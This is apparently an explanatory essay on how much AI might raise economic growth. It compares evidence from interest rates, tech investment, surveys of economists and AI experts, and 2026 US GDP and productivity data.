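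The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), compared with about 4.5% in February 2025. These yields include compensation for inflation, so if investors expect inflation to average 2.5% over the next decade, the real yield is about 2.5%.

Several things besides AI have pushed yields up. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October and that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December and again in January. AI can also raise rates even if no one expects faster growth, because technology companies borrow heavily to build data centres. Halperin mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion.

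Interest rates might also stay low even if investors expected fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the people whose saving determines bond prices expect to consume less.

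*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (*Marginal Revolution*, 2025) raised another objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brought new products, such as treatments that add decades of life, an extra dollar could stay valuable to people who were already rich. If so, they would keep saving, and interest rates would rise less.

Companies' investment suggests much higher expectations than bonds do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. In the paper's model, spending on that scale makes sense only if the companies expect AI to become about 2.7 times as productive.

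That improvement alone would add five percentage points to total growth by 2030, or a little over one point a year. Further breakthroughs could raise the total to 58 points. In the long run, Wachter and Wachter's model gives average growth of about 7% a year. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, because people save more when the future is so uncertain. Their growth figures assume that companies are investing sensibly, which could be wrong. Telecom companies also expected large profits in the late 1990s, when they laid too much cable.

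The reaction of bonds to news about AI is a more direct test. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

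This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if AI speeds up growth. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted an earlier version of the study and answered its title question with "No". But in their July 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the price of government debt.

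They can't tell what investors expect AI to do. In their simplest model, each release lowers expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Thirty releases would lower it by 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth and hard to believe. Maresca's explanation, or one in which AI improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer, seems more plausible.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. If a share pays a dividend of $5 that grows by 2% a year, and investors require a return of 7%, the share is worth 5/(0.07 − 0.02), or $100. If dividend growth and the required return both rise by five percentage points, the share is still worth $100. Competition could also pass most of AI's benefits to customers instead of shareholders.

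The S&P 500 closed at 7,297 on 4 December, up 6.6% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% that day after reports that it would file its accounts late and that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Such news concerns which companies profit from AI and when, and has little to do with how much AI could eventually add to GDP.

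Cowen is still right that investors show no confidence that explosive growth is coming soon. But markets don't support his half-point estimate over growth of 4 or 5%, and low interest rates would not rule out faster growth if Maresca or Wachter and Wachter are right. Market prices could also be wrong. In the 2023 post that first made the interest-rate argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accepted that markets might be badly underestimating how soon advanced AI will arrive.

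### How forecasters reach their figures

The lowest forecasts come from estimating how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks and cut their costs by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain in total factor productivity (TFP) of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

Other economists used similar methods and got higher figures. In a 2024 paper for a European Central Bank (ECB) conference, Antonin Bergeaud estimated a gain of about 3% for the euro area, or 0.3 points a year over ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies by Filippucci and colleagues. The first, from 2024, found a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year in TFP. The second, an OECD study from 2025, found that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour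 productivity in the countries most exposed to it.

These estimates are based on AI that existed at the time or seemed close, so Acemoglu's low figure is not a forecast for superintelligent AI. If AI instead affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, his multiplication would give a gain of 25%, or more than two percentage points a year over a decade.

Higher forecasts rely more on judgement. Amodei gave his range of 10 to 15% a year to *The New York Times* in February 2026. That September, Moll and Imas called 4 to 5% a reasonable baseline but stressed that it was not a forecast. They have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 14%, so winning would be weak evidence for their baseline.

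### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey so far, from October 2025 to February 2026. It included 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants spent about eight hours on it on average and explained their reasoning.

Respondents first gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030:

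- In the slow scenario, AI assists people. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

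An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios didn't specify how widely people would use AI, so respondents could still expect regulation or slow adoption to hold it back. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

The next table shows each group's median forecasts of annual growth in total US GDP. The ranges in the last column run from the typical respondent's low estimate (a 10% chance that growth is lower) to the typical high estimate (a 10% chance that growth is higher).

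| Group | 2045–49, all scenarios considered | 2025–29, if AI advances rapidly | 2045–49, if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

In the rapid scenario, the economists forecast growth of 3.5%, a percentage point more than Cowen. This is a fairer comparison than their overall forecast of 2.5%, which matches his, because they mostly expected weaker AI than he does.

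They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in that scenario. That fall alone would take almost half a percentage point a year off growth, so their 3.5% forecast implies a larger rise in output per worker than it would if the share held steady.

Even so, 3.5% is low for a world where machines can do most work as cheaply as people. In the weak-link model with σ at 0.3, unlimited machine output in 95% of tasks would add 4.5 percentage points to annual growth over 30 years. The economists must therefore expect people to use the machines slowly or only in part of the economy. The reasons they give include past growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and shortages of infrastructure.

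Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known figures. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and location changed the results little. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) predicted that the survey would remain "the best set of estimates we have" for some time.

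### Why forecasters still disagree

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, but Karger and colleagues later found the opposite. Differences between scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts, according to the thread that *Marginal Revolution* quotes. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if everyone knew which scenario would come true.

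That figure probably understates how much AI's abilities matter. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they combined the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate, and this limits the influence of people who expect explosive growth. The rapid scenario also leaves some tasks to people, and growth theory suggests that automating all tasks rather than most could make an enormous difference.

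| Forecast | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Tasks affected × cost saved | AI adds 0.07 points a year to TFP growth |
| Bergeaud, for the ECB | 2024 | Similar, for the euro area | AI adds about 0.3 points a year to TFP growth |
| OECD | 2025 | Similar, by industry | AI adds 0.4–1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth |
| Cowen | 2025–26 | Judgement | AI adds 0.5 points a year |
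| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | Survey | 3.5% total growth in 2045–49 if AI advances rapidly |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | Judgement | 4–5% growth as a baseline |
| Wachter and Wachter | June 2026 | Inferred from investment | About 7% average growth in the long run |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Judgement | 10–15% growth |

Moll and Imas suggest that AI insiders extrapolate to the rest of the economy from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work dramatically. They also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models. Economists may make a similar mistake by extrapolating from a period when no technology could replace most workers. Coey attributes the gap between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take weak links.

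None of the groups has a record of forecasting anything like superintelligent AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so, so their record is little guide to how accurately they can forecast GDP in 2050. The survey is good evidence that economists can expect powerful AI without expecting double-digit growth, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast the economy would grow.

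### Growth and productivity in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in three years, but one quarter is weak evidence of the trend. Growth was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, according to a chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%. Much of the upward revision to investment came from new software price data, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026).

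Building data centres accounts for part of this growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37% in the first estimate, while investment in housing fell by 3.3% as data centres crowded out home building.

But much of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on servers and $80 million of that pays for imports, investment rises by $100 million but GDP by only $20 million. Imports of all kinds took 2.58 percentage points off growth in the third quarter.

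Economists disagree about how much AI investment adds to growth after subtracting imports. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that it added 0.4 percentage points in 2025, while Goldman Sachs economists put the net contribution at zero. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the five large technology companies doubled their spending one year and kept it at that level the next, the second year's spending would add nothing to growth.

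Gains from using AI should show up in productivity instead. Output per hour in American business rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The later revision to GDP could raise that figure to about 2.4%. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

That improvement of 0.7 points is larger than Cowen's half-point, but AI can't explain most of it. It began three years before ChatGPT, and productivity growth has not clearly risen since AI use became common. The current rate is also close to the average since the Second World War. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* found early in 2026 that AI was improving much faster than its effect on output was growing. Workers' share of business output fell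 to 53% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Automation could cause such a fall, but the share was already declining long before generative AI.

These figures describe an economy in which most firms still use AI lightly, if at all, so they can't show what superintelligent AI would do. Confirming Cowen's forecast from such figures would also take decades, because annual US growth typically varies by about two percentage points around its average. Distinguishing an average of 2.5% from 2% with the usual statistical confidence would take roughly 60 years of data, while growth of 10% would be obvious within a year or two.
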